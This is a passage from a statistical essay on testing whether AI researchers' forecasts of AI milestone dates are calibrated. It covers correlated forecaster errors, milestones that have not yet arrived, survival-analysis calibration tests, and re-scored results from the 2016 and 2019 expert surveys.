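Experts may also state tails that are too thin. When Rongen and colleagues tried to recover deleted percentiles, the experts' answers implied thin-tailed distributions more often than fat-tailed ones. *Expectations Formation with Fat-Tailed Processes* finds that firms' sales growth has fat tails, and that the pattern of errors in forecasting it fits a model in which forecasters don't fully recognise this. If AI experts make the same mistake, their 80% intervals could be about right while their 99th-percentile dates are far too early.

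## Many experts, few independent outcomes

A survey in which 300 experts date ten milestones produces 3,000 PIT values but only ten actual dates to test them against, so the large number of forecasts doesn't solve the small-sample problem. If a milestone arrives four years later than most of the panel expected, nearly all 300 forecasts for it will be too early because of the same surprise.

Treating the scores as independent when they aren't can make a trivial result look decisive. Suppose the 3,000 normal scores average 0.1. If they were independent, the average would be 5.5 standard errors from zero. If all the experts gave identical forecasts, there would effectively be only ten scores, and the average would be 0.3 standard errors from zero. Real panels fall between these extremes because experts partly disagree.

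### Effective sample size

Take n scores, each with a variance of 1, and suppose every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(z̄) = (n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent scores has variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would pin down the average equally well:

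m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that such limits tend to be "remarkably low" for sources with jointly normal errors.

### How closely forecasters' errors agree

In the 40 expert panels whose point forecasts had such heavy tails, Cooke also measured how similar the experts' errors were, and the PIT values of two experts on the same panel had an average correlation of 0.39. If normal scores correlate equally strongly, 300 experts count as about 2.6 independent ones on each milestone, while 30 experts count as 2.4. Recruiting more experts would therefore add almost nothing. If the ten milestones are independent of each other, the 3,000 scores are equivalent to about 26 independent scores. This is more than one per milestone because averaging cancels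 part of each expert's individual error.

Cooke found much less clustering in whether experts' 90% intervals contained the true value. A large panel may therefore reveal more about overconfidence than about early bias, though tests still rejected independence for most experts.

Other estimates for people vary widely. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), 93% of the studies Wilson tested had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. The 0.67 figure presumably describes the most similar pairs on each panel, since Cooke's average is much lower.

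AI forecasters seem to make more similar errors than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro says the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, though the formula above gives 1.2.

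The 0.77 correlation doesn't show that the models reason alike, because part of it comes from the outcomes they share. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who give heads a 50% chance on the same fair coin tosses therefore have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. This is still the relevant correlation for counting independent outcomes.

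Studies of AI models on other tasks, and of epidemic forecasts, show the same loss of information:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave estimation questions to small language models. Different models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Once the error that a model's answers to a question had in common was removed, the rest was almost uncorrelated.
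- *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models that forecast COVID-19. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, compared with a theoretical 97% for independent and unbiased models.

### Milestones with common causes

The milestones themselves may also be correlated. If a general advance in language models comes sooner than anyone expected, AI may reach milestones in translation, programming and mathematics early. A chip shortage could delay all three.

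With r = 0.3, ten milestones count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. The invented expert's average score is still 0.60, but the test statistic falls from 1.90 to 0.99 and the p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.32. The last column below shows how often the ordinary test, which assumes independence, would reject a calibrated expert at the 5% level.

| Correlation r | Effective size of ten milestones | Limit with unlimited milestones | Corrected p-value for mean bias | False alarms without correction |
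|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | 0.06 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.17 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.32 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.42 | 40% |

A correlation of only 0.1 triples the false alarm rate. *Concerning the Effect of Intraclass Correlation on Certain Significance Tests* (Walsh, 1947) examines how equal correlation affects tests designed for independent data. Using the t-test doesn't help, because correlation makes the average more variable and also shrinks the estimated spread. With ten milestones and r = 0.3, the t-test's false alarm rate is 35%.

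None of the studies above measures r for AI milestones. Cooke reports a correlation of 0.06 between questions, but this appears to measure whether experts who were high relative to the panel on one question were also high on another. An error shared equally by the whole panel wouldn't show up. Cooke and colleagues note that Wilson's work found very few experts whose errors were strongly correlated between questions. That is mildly reassuring, but the studies covered fields from volcanoes to food poisoning, and AI milestones probably share more causes than many of their test questions did.

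Choosing test questions also involves a trade-off between relevance and independence. *Performance of Expert Judgement Methods with Expert Modelling* (van Rooij, 2005) points out that analysts choose test questions because they expect them to be related to the unknown quantity of interest, so the questions are plausibly related to each other too. Ten milestones from unrelated areas of AI would be closer to independent, but a good record on them would be less relevant to any one forecast.

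### How a shared surprise hides overconfidence

A simple model produces equal correlation. Each score combines a common shock C, which is the same for every milestone, with a separate surprise eᵢ:

zᵢ = √r C + √(1 − r) eᵢ.

If C and the eᵢ are independent standard normal variables, each score has variance 1 and each pair has correlation r. Subtracting the average score removes C, so the expected sample variance is 1 − r instead of 1.

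With r = 0.3, a calibrated expert's scores therefore have an expected sample variance of 0.7 around their own average. An expert whose errors are 1.2 times the stated size would have an expected variance of 1.0 and look perfectly calibrated on this measure. If the errors are 1.5 times the stated size, the one-sided variance test on ten milestones detects the overconfidence 29% of the time, compared with 58% if the milestones were independent. The shock also moves all ten scores in the same direction, which looks like systematic bias.

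If the analyst knew that r was 0.3, they could adjust the tests for it. For the variance test, they would divide the sum of squared deviations by 0.7 before using the chi-square table. The results for the invented expert change as follows.

| Test | p-value if r = 0 | p-value if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance fixed | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Mean, variance estimated | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Variance (one-sided) | 0.06 | 0.005 |
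| Second moment about zero (one-sided) | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The evidence for early bias nearly disappears, but the evidence for overconfidence becomes much stronger. Scores with a common cause should be close together, but this expert's run from −1.6 to 2.9. I wouldn't rely much on the 0.005, though, because the wide spread could also mean that r is lower than 0.3.

### Testing the panel or its members

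The easiest way to deal with correlated experts is to pool their forecasts into one curve per milestone and test the ten resulting scores. The test then doesn't need to account for correlation between experts, only for correlation between milestones. The result applies to the pooled forecasts, not to any individual expert.

Averaging the experts' own scores for each milestone is not a substitute. If 300 calibrated experts' scores have a correlation of 0.39, their average has a variance of about 0.39. A variance test that compares this with 1 could easily pass an overconfident panel. A t-test on the ten averages avoids this problem but tests only for bias.

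Another option is to test each expert separately and report how many fail. On average, 5% of calibrated experts should fail a test at the 5% level, but they all face the same ten dates, so they tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between experts is 0.39 and the milestones are independent, the share of a large calibrated panel failing the mean test would be below 3% about half the time and at least 17% one time in twenty. A binomial test that treated the 300 results as independent would therefore often be wrong.

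Testing experts separately shows how much they differ, which the pooled curve hides. But a common shock can also distort the rankings. If AI progress is unusually fast, the experts with the earliest dates will look best on milestone after milestone, and they may owe each of those results to the same luck.

### Resampling milestones and families

To resample whole milestones, the analyst draws ten milestones at random with replacement and keeps each milestone's 300 forecasts together. This preserves the correlation between experts but treats the milestones as independent. If some milestones share causes, the analyst can instead resample families of related milestones. For example, the invented expert's ten milestones might belong to five families.

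| Family | Normal scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 2.0, 2.9 | 2.45 |
| Science | 0.1, 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Language | 0.4, 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Software | −0.9, 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Mathematics | −1.6, −0.3 | −0.95 |

About a third of the bootstrap samples would contain no robotics, so the result would depend heavily on one family. A t-test on the five averages, with four degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of 0.35. This p-value is exact if the averages are independent and normal with equal variances, which are strong assumptions for five families.

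A sign-change test assumes only that the families' averages are independent and, if there is no bias, symmetric around zero. Each average is then as likely to be positive as negative, so the analyst compares the observed overall average with those under every combination of signs. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reviews this method for data with a small, fixed number of clusters. Five families allow 32 combinations, and 16 of them give an overall average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.50. If all five averages had the same sign, the p-value would be 2/32, or about 0.06, the lowest possible with five families. The test can't reject at the 5% level with fewer than six.

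How milestones are grouped into families matters too. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that groups that are too small generally cause many false rejections, while groups that are too broad reduce power and can also cause some false rejections. They say no number of groups guarantees reliable results, since the standard method can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in bad ones. Very uneven group sizes are a common cause of unreliable results, and a survey with twelve language milestones and one robotics milestone would have them. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests giving each block of related events equal weight when scoring forecasters, so that near-duplicates don't count twice.

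For the full table of 300 experts by ten milestones, one option is two-way clustering, which MacKinnon and colleagues describe. It allows for correlated errors among forecasts of the same milestone and among forecasts by the same expert. It adds the variances from the two groupings and subtracts their overlap. This would account for an expert who is optimistic about everything, but the milestone side still has only ten clusters. The method also assumes that different experts' errors on different milestones are independent, which would be false if a shock affected AI progress as a whole.

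### Why r is so hard to estimate

An analyst could instead fit the common-shock model directly, with a constant bias μ added to every score. But ten milestones affected by one shock provide only one draw of C. Their average score estimates μ + √r C, and the analyst can't separate the two terms using the scores alone. An expert with a permanent early bias and an expert caught by one unlucky slowdown can have the same ten scores. The spread of the scores doesn't determine r either, because low correlation with correctly stated widths can produce the same spread as high correlation with widths that are too narrow.

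The analyst can estimate the correlation within a family by comparing the variation within families to the variation between them. For the invented expert, the estimate is 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.95. The estimate also leaves out any shock common to all five families. A more realistic model would let a shock affect some milestones more than others, as a language-model breakthrough presumably affects programming more than laundry folding, but that would require estimating more quantities from the same ten scores.

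It seems more honest to choose several values of the correlation r in advance and report the test under each. If a panel's early bias is significant at r = 0 but not at r = 0.1, the evidence is weak, because nobody can rule out a correlation that small.

Adding forecasts from different periods helps more than adding experts, because different periods can bring different shocks. In Spiro's data, the Metaculus community's probabilities were on average 25 percentage points too high on 16 technology questions resolved before November 2022, and 8 points too low on eight resolved later. The samples are tiny and the questions differed, so this may be noise, but an analyst with only the earlier questions could easily have mistaken the error for a permanent bias. Repeated surveys provide less new evidence when they ask about the same milestones, because all their forecasts for a milestone are tested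 against the same arrival date.

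## Milestones that have not happened yet

The tests described so far need an actual date for every milestone, but an analyst who checks a survey after a few years will have dates for only some of them. Testing only the milestones that have happened is a mistake, because the first to happen tend to be the ones that came sooner than forecast.

Suppose an expert gives each of 100 milestones an exponential distribution with a median of ten years, and these forecasts are exactly right. The probability of arrival within five years is

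F(5) = 1 − 2^(−5/10) = 0.29,

so about 29 milestones have arrived when the analyst checks after five years. Their PIT values all lie between 0 and 0.29 and average 0.15, although the forecasts are perfect. As normal scores, they average −1.17 and have a variance of 0.26. The expert seems to have given dates that were much too late and distributions that were much too wide. Just ten arrivals with that average would give a p-value of 0.0002 in the test of the mean.

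Selection can also hide a real error. If the true median wait is 20 years, only about 16 of the 100 milestones arrive within five years, but their PIT values still average 0.15. An analyst who looked only at these 16 would conclude that the expert's dates were too late, even though the true median wait is twice the expert's forecast.

### Lehmann's study of early outcomes

The same problem affects yes-or-no questions with a deadline. A question can resolve to "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve to "no" only at the deadline. Before then, events that happened are overrepresented among the resolved questions.

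*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) showed this with a simulation of 100,000 independent events, each with a random deadline. A perfect forecaster gave the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann checked the resolved questions at ten points in time. At every point but the last, the events in those questions had happened more often than forecast. The forecasts looked calibrated only after all the deadlines had passed.

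Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events from Metaculus, collected in August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after the collection date, and all 35 had necessarily happened already. Including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The shift was small, but these were only 1.7% of the events. The distortion is far larger in the exponential example, where 71% of the milestones are still open after five years.

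To correct for the bias, Lehmann keeps only the questions whose deadlines had passed when the data were collected. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026. The Taliban captured it in 2021, but the filter excludes the question from any analysis before the deadline. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the same bias.

The filter doesn't remove biases in the forecasts themselves. Lehmann describes one that comes from incentives. If the event happens early, forecasters who put more probability on early dates get their good scores sooner, so impatient forecasters may exaggerate the chance of an early arrival. This would make their forecasts too early, whereas the selection effect makes forecasts look too late. The two could partly cancel in unfiltered data.

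A timeline question often has no deadline, or one decades away, so filtering could leave nothing to test. Lehmann therefore prefers to collect probability distributions over time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck an area where the Survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can fully check the 30-year probabilities until 2038, but a probability for each year would have allowed a check at any time. Without yearly probabilities, an analyst has to assume, for example, that the yearly risk is constant. A 10% risk over 30 years would then mean a 3.8% risk over the first 11.

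With a full distribution, the analyst can read off F(c), the forecast probability that a milestone would arrive by the date of the check, c. This turns every timeline into a yes-or-no question whose deadline has just passed. The analyst still has to include the milestones that haven't arrived, because calculating PIT values only for those that have would bring the selection bias back.

The list of milestones must also date from the time of the forecasts, as a survey questionnaire does. A list compiled later from news about AI breakthroughs is less likely to include milestones that nobody has reached.

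### Counting the arrivals

The simplest valid test compares the number of milestones reached by the check with the number the expert expected, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities:

expected arrivals = Σ Fᵢ(c).

If the milestones are independent, the variance of the count is Σ Fᵢ(c)(1 − Fᵢ(c)). Positive correlation makes the count vary more, so the p-values below would be too small.

Suppose an expert forecast when twelve milestones would arrive, and the forecasts gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of arriving by the time of the check. The expected number of arrivals is 5, with a standard deviation of 1.4, but only the first and fourth milestones have arrived. If the expert were calibrated, two or fewer milestones would arrive 3.4% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.07. This is moderate evidence that the forecast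 dates were too early.

The count test doesn't use arrival dates, which is useful when a milestone has clearly been reached but people disagree about when. It also doesn't need a fitted curve if the experts gave probabilities for a fixed horizon and the analyst waits until that horizon. But its power is modest. In the exponential example, where real waits are twice as long as forecast, the test needs about 80 independent milestones for an 80% chance of detecting the error at a five-year check.

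Opposite errors can cancel in the total. An expert who expected four robotics milestones and one in mathematics, but got one and four, would have the total exactly right. Medical researchers partly address this with a test called 1-calibration, which *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2020) explains in detail. The test sorts cases by their forecast probability at a chosen date, divides them into groups, and compares expected and observed events in each group. Of the twelve milestones, the forecasts implied 3.9 arrivals among the six most likely and 1.1 among the other six, but only 2 and 0 arrived. Both groups fell short, so their errors don't cancel each other in the total. Twelve milestones are too few to divide into many more groups, and errors within a group can still cancel.

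### Rescaling the PIT values

The analyst can also use the dates of the milestones that have arrived, as long as each PIT value is compared with the largest value it could have had by the check. The rescaled value is

v = u / F(c).

If the forecasts are calibrated, v is uniform between 0 and 1 among the milestones that have arrived. For any p between 0 and 1, v is at most p when u is at most pF(c), which happens with probability pF(c). Dividing by F(c), the probability that the milestone has arrived, gives p. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) gives the general formula for outcomes between any two values a and b, (F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)). For a timeline, a is the date of the forecast and b is the date of the check.

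In the exponential example, a perfect forecaster's rescaled values average 0.5, as they should, but the values hardly change when the forecasts are badly wrong.

| Real median wait (forecast: 10 years) | Arrivals in five years, out of 100 | Average u of arrivals | Average v of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 10 years | 29 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 16 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

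A test of the average v would need about 3,000 arrivals to detect the error in the last row with 80% power. It needs so many because, over five years, exponential curves with medians of 10 and 20 years differ mainly in height, and rescaling removes that difference.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, make the same distinction for extreme events such as heavy rain, separating how often outcomes exceed a threshold from how far they exceed it. They show that a forecast can be right about either and wrong about the other. A forecaster who overstates every probability beyond the threshold by the same factor passes the check on size, however large the factor. In another example, the outcome is drawn from one exponential distribution and the forecast is another, with rates that vary independently. The forecaster gets the frequency of extremes right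 on average but badly misjudges their size. The equivalent for timelines is to report both the count test and a test of the rescaled values. The two results are independent if the milestones are independent and the forecasts are calibrated.

Each PIT value should be rescaled by its own milestone's F(c) before pooling. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) constructs an example with two types of forecast, which correctly give 20% and 10% chances of exceeding a threshold. The pooled PIT values are perfectly uniform, but both types are wrong about how far outcomes go past the threshold. Pooling hides these errors because the threshold falls at a different point in each type's distribution. Similarly, any check date falls at different points in the forecast distributions for near and distant AI milestones.

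For the twelve invented milestones, suppose the two that arrived had PIT values of 0.72 and 0.45. Dividing these by the forecast probabilities of arrival by the cutoff date, 0.9 and 0.6, gives 0.80 and 0.75, so both arrived fairly late in the time available. If the forecasts were calibrated, two such values would average 0.775 or more about 10% of the time.

### Using arrivals and open milestones together

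Mitchell and Weale (2022), in *Censored Density Forecasts*, combine both kinds of evidence to test economic forecasts. The Bank of England's fan charts, which show the range of likely inflation and growth, describe only the central 90% of the distribution. Mitchell and Weale's test therefore uses the share of outcomes outside this range and the distribution of those inside it, but not how far outside the range an outcome falls. In a timeline check, the unobserved period after the check date corresponds to the region outside the range.

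A censored likelihood applies the idea to normal scores. An arrival contributes the probability density of its score, as before. An open milestone contributes the probability of a score above Φ⁻¹(F(c)), because the analyst knows only that it will arrive after the check. R Documentation's *BerkowitzTest* describes a censored version of Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test for testing one tail. A timeline version needs a separate cutoff for each milestone.

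With the variance fixed at 1, this method estimates that the forecasts for the twelve milestones are 1.1 standard deviations early. The likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.01 and a closely related score test gives 0.03, so the exact figure is not very reliable with so few milestones. Both are lower than the count test's 0.07. In the likelihood, an open milestone with a forecast probability of 0.8 counts as stronger evidence than one with a probability of 0.1. The likelihood also depends on how late the two arrivals came.

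### D-calibration and its successors

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate forecasts of survival while many patients are still alive. Haider and colleagues developed D-calibration, short for distributional calibration, for this purpose. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, usually ten, and uses a chi-square test to check whether each contains its share of PIT values. (They work with the probability of survival, 1 − u, but the test is the same.)

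The method spreads each open milestone over the bins where its PIT value could still fall, in proportion to the space left in each. If a milestone is still open at its 75% date, its PIT value must lie between 0.75 and 1, so the method adds 0.2 of a milestone to the 0.7–0.8 bin and 0.4 to each of the last two. Haider and colleagues prove that every bin still has the right expected share when the forecasts are correct.

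The method's drawback is that it fills in missing outcomes by assuming the forecasts are right, which is the hypothesis being tested. With four bins, the twelve invented milestones give these results.

| PIT value | Expected arrivals by the check | Actual arrivals | D-calibration total (3 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.9 |
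| 0.75 to 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.6 |

D-calibration gives a p-value of 0.37, which is far from rejecting calibration. The ten open milestones supply most of the totals in the last column. Milestones with almost no chance of arriving before the check flatten the histogram most, because the method spreads each one nearly evenly over all the bins. A survey with many distant milestones would therefore tend to pass.

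Haider and colleagues recognised this weakness, and it seems to affect their own results. They tested six survival models on eight medical data sets. On the two data sets with the most open cases (84% and 86%), every model passed D-calibration with a p-value above 0.75. A random survival forest passed on the breast cancer data although it failed 1-calibration at all five dates they tried. On a brain cancer data set with only 17% of cases open, three of the six models failed D-calibration.

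Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, used simulations to measure the loss of power. With 1,000 patients, 20% of them censored, D-calibration at the 5% level rejected the correct model only 1.7% of the time. Their alternative, A-calibration, counts only events that have happened and lowers the expected number in each bin to allow for censoring. It had similar or better power in nearly all their comparisons. On data from 2,982 breast cancer patients, 57% of them censored, a crude model based only on age had an average p-value of 0.34 under D-calibration and 0.02 under A-calibration.

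A-calibration has to estimate how censoring would have affected the patients who died, since nobody knows when they would otherwise have left the study. With AI timelines, every milestone has the same check date, so the analyst can calculate the expected arrivals exactly, as in the second column of the table. The two arrivals came in the middle bins, and the first bin was empty although 2.5 arrivals were expected there. With so few expected arrivals, the analyst should simulate the p-value from the stated forecasts instead of using a chi-square table.

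Both methods depend on the choice of bins. *A new goodness of fit test for uniform distribution with censored observations* (2021) develops a uniformity test that allows for open cases and doesn't rely on a chi-square comparison of bins. Other researchers have also used D-calibration to improve forecasts. *X-CAL* (2021) makes it part of the objective for training a survival model, and *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) adjusts a model's forecasts after training to improve their calibration. These methods learn from data on large numbers of patients, and AI surveys have no equivalent data.

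### When the check date or the milestone list is biased

Survival tests generally assume that censoring is unrelated to when the event would have happened, apart from factors the forecasts already account for. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, warns that D-calibration isn't robust to violations of this assumption when analysts handle censored cases with Kaplan-Meier curves, a standard estimate of survival in a population.

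A check date fixed in advance satisfies the assumption, but choosing to run the test just after a burst of AI breakthroughs violates it, because that choice makes a high count more likely. Dropping a milestone because progress has stalled, or because its definition now seems outdated, also biases the test towards early arrivals. If a benchmark's owners stop accepting results before any system reaches the target score, the milestone should count as open at the date they stopped, unless they stopped because progress was slow.

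Milestones that may never happen are a problem for ordinary PIT values, even after a very long wait. If an expert gives an 80% chance that a milestone will ever arrive, its PIT value u can't exceed 0.8. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) identifies the same problem in medicine, where a patient who dies of one disease can no longer die of another. D-calibration needs a new definition in that setting. The count test and the rescaled values need no change, because they use only the probabilities up to the check date. The analyst can treat "never" as one of the possible outcomes after that date.

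### The untested part of the distribution

The valid tests in this section don't use forecast probabilities for dates after the check, so they give the same result for any two experts whose curves match up to that point. For example, both might give a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the check date, while one gives it a 95% chance within another six years and the other only a 40% chance by 2100. The three curves in the earlier example would also be hard to tell apart with a check after ten years, because they nearly agree until then and differ mainly in the late tail.

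Overconfidence is especially hard to detect at an early check, because the very late arrivals that would reveal it haven't happened yet. The only visible sign is an excess of very early arrivals, which looks like late bias. Suppose an expert's normal scores average zero but have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. At a check when F(c) is 0.29 for every milestone, we would expect about 36 out of 100 to have arrived instead of 29. If the same expert's forecasts are also early by 0.27 standard deviations, the expected count is 29, and the count test can't detect either fault.

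The censored likelihood can estimate both early bias and overconfidence, but only by assuming that the scores are normal and inferring the late tail from the early one. Even if the scores are normal, estimating the spread at this check takes about 4.6 times as many milestones as estimating it equally precisely after all of them have arrived. If delays have a heavier tail than early arrivals, as seems plausible for technology, the estimate of the spread could be badly wrong, and the early data wouldn't reveal the error.

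To test more of the distribution, the analyst can include every milestone whose 90% date has passed (the date by which the expert gave it a 90% chance of arriving), whether or not it has arrived. This avoids the bias of selecting milestones by outcome, since the expert set those dates in advance. But it usually leaves only milestones that the expert expected soon. An exponential forecast with a median of ten years, for example, has a 90% date 33 years away. In a panel, the method also over-represents the experts with the earliest dates, so any early bias found this way may not apply to the others.

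## Results for surveys of AI researchers

The oldest recorded AI timelines are single dates, not probability distributions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common forecast put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and older predictions that had already failed.

The failures are not good evidence of early bias, because no other result was possible. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and none could yet have proved too late. This is the reverse of the selection effect that Lehmann studied. All 95 predictions also concern a single milestone, and dates without ranges can't be used to test for overconfidence. Better tests became possible in 2016, when surveys began asking researchers for several probabilities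 or dates on each of many milestones.

### The 2016 survey

The first ESPAI round had 352 respondents and covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the dates by which they thought each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

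Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. A lab might need a year to do a feasible task, so he counted a task as feasible 5.5 years after the survey if an AI had publicly done it by the time he checked. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about 9, an estimate he made by eye, sorting the milestones into rough probability bands.

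| Forecast chance at 5.5 years | Milestones | Expected to be reached | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |
| All | 32 | 9.4 | 10 |

A total of 10 is almost exactly what a calibrated panel would get. If the milestones were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 7 would also be unremarkable. A total of 15, the top of Levermore's interval, would give a p-value of about 0.03 and suggest that the forecasts were too late. But a correlation of 0.1 between the yes-or-no outcomes would double the standard deviation, and 15 would then be within the normal range.

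Levermore also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. For example, an 80% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.64. The experts scored 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

The experts had the overall pace right, but their distinctions between milestones barely improved their score. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the panel's average probability, 29%, would have scored about 0.215. Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest stated one, which he thought penalised the experts, but interpolating between the stated dates still gives a score of about 0.22.

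He did find some sign that the experts knew which tasks would come first. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. But he did this only once, and the average score over all possible shuffles is better, at about 0.27. AI had reached four of the eight milestones whose median dates had passed, compared with six of the other 24. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the experts' favour about 19% of the time.

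His most useful comparison for early and late bias moves all the dates together:

| Forecast dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| As stated | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 |

(Levermore gives both figures for the last row.) Counting arrivals also shows no general early or late bias in the 2016 medians at this date. With linear interpolation between the stated dates, forecast waits 1.5 times shorter would have implied about 15 arrivals, and waits 1.5 times longer about 5. Ten arrivals would fit either forecast poorly, with p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.03 if the milestones were independent.

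These results show little about overconfidence. Only one milestone, poker, had reached its 90% date by the 5.5-year point, so the check barely tested the forecasts' late tails. The likelier milestones arrived slightly less often than forecast and the less likely ones slightly more often. Both differences are in the direction of overconfidence, but neither is statistically significant.

The result also comes from only one question format, in which respondents gave the number of years until a milestone reached a fixed probability. Other respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, which often implied later dates. For a song good enough for the US top forty, for example, the median respondent gave 10 years for a 50% chance, but those asked about 10 years gave a probability of only 27.5%. Levermore compared the two formats on ten milestones and found that fixed-horizon forecasts were later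 for five, the same for three and earlier for two. If fixed-horizon forecasts were later overall, ten arrivals would look more like late bias.

### An even split that isn't a valid test

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, graded the same 32 milestones in 2023 and compared each with its median date. He found six forecasts too early and six too late, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. (His table seems to show seven too early, but one more makes little difference.)

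The even split can't be used as a sign test because the comparison treats the two sides unequally. All six "too late" forecasts had medians in 2026, and Alexander counted them only because AI had reached those milestones early. Alexander left out other milestones with 2026 medians, such as assembling any Lego set, because they were still unresolved.

A fairer sign test uses only milestones whose medians had passed before the check, whether or not AI had reached them. Nine milestones had medians before the end of 2022. By Alexander's dates, AI reached two within half a year of the median and the other seven later or not at all. Dropping the two near-ties leaves seven forecasts, all of them too early (p = 0.016). On its own, this looks like clear early bias.

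But Alexander recorded when tasks were achieved, while the survey asked when they would be feasible. If each completed task became feasible a year before someone did it, the split changes to five too early, one too late and three about right, and the p-value rises to 0.22. Whether the near-term forecasts fail the test therefore depends on the feasibility wording in the survey question.

The clause also affects the results for the early tail. By the 5.5-year point, 28 milestones had passed their 10% dates, so about three should have arrived before those dates if the forecasts were well calibrated. None clearly did by the dates in Alexander's table. If the milestones became feasible a year earlier than the table shows, between one and four did. The count is a range because several arrivals would fall almost exactly on their 10% dates.

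It would be wrong to move every 2016 date later, even though the sign test suggests the forecasts were too early. That test excludes distant milestones, several of which arrived before their median forecast dates. In Levermore's count, which includes distant milestones, the early and late errors roughly cancel.

### The 2019 survey and what counts as an achievement

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences in late 2019, with some corrected questionnaires in March 2020. They analysed forecasts from 296 new respondents and separately recontacted people from the 2016 survey. The new group's list had 22 milestones, 18 of them from the 2016 survey, and each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts.

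They dropped the word "feasible" and asked when an AI would achieve each task publicly, which makes the outcome easier to judge. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and used the median shape and scale as the group's forecast. For both surveys, they then compared the expected number of tasks achieved by 1 January 2022 with the actual number.

| Survey | Expected arrivals | 95% interval | Actual arrivals |
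|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

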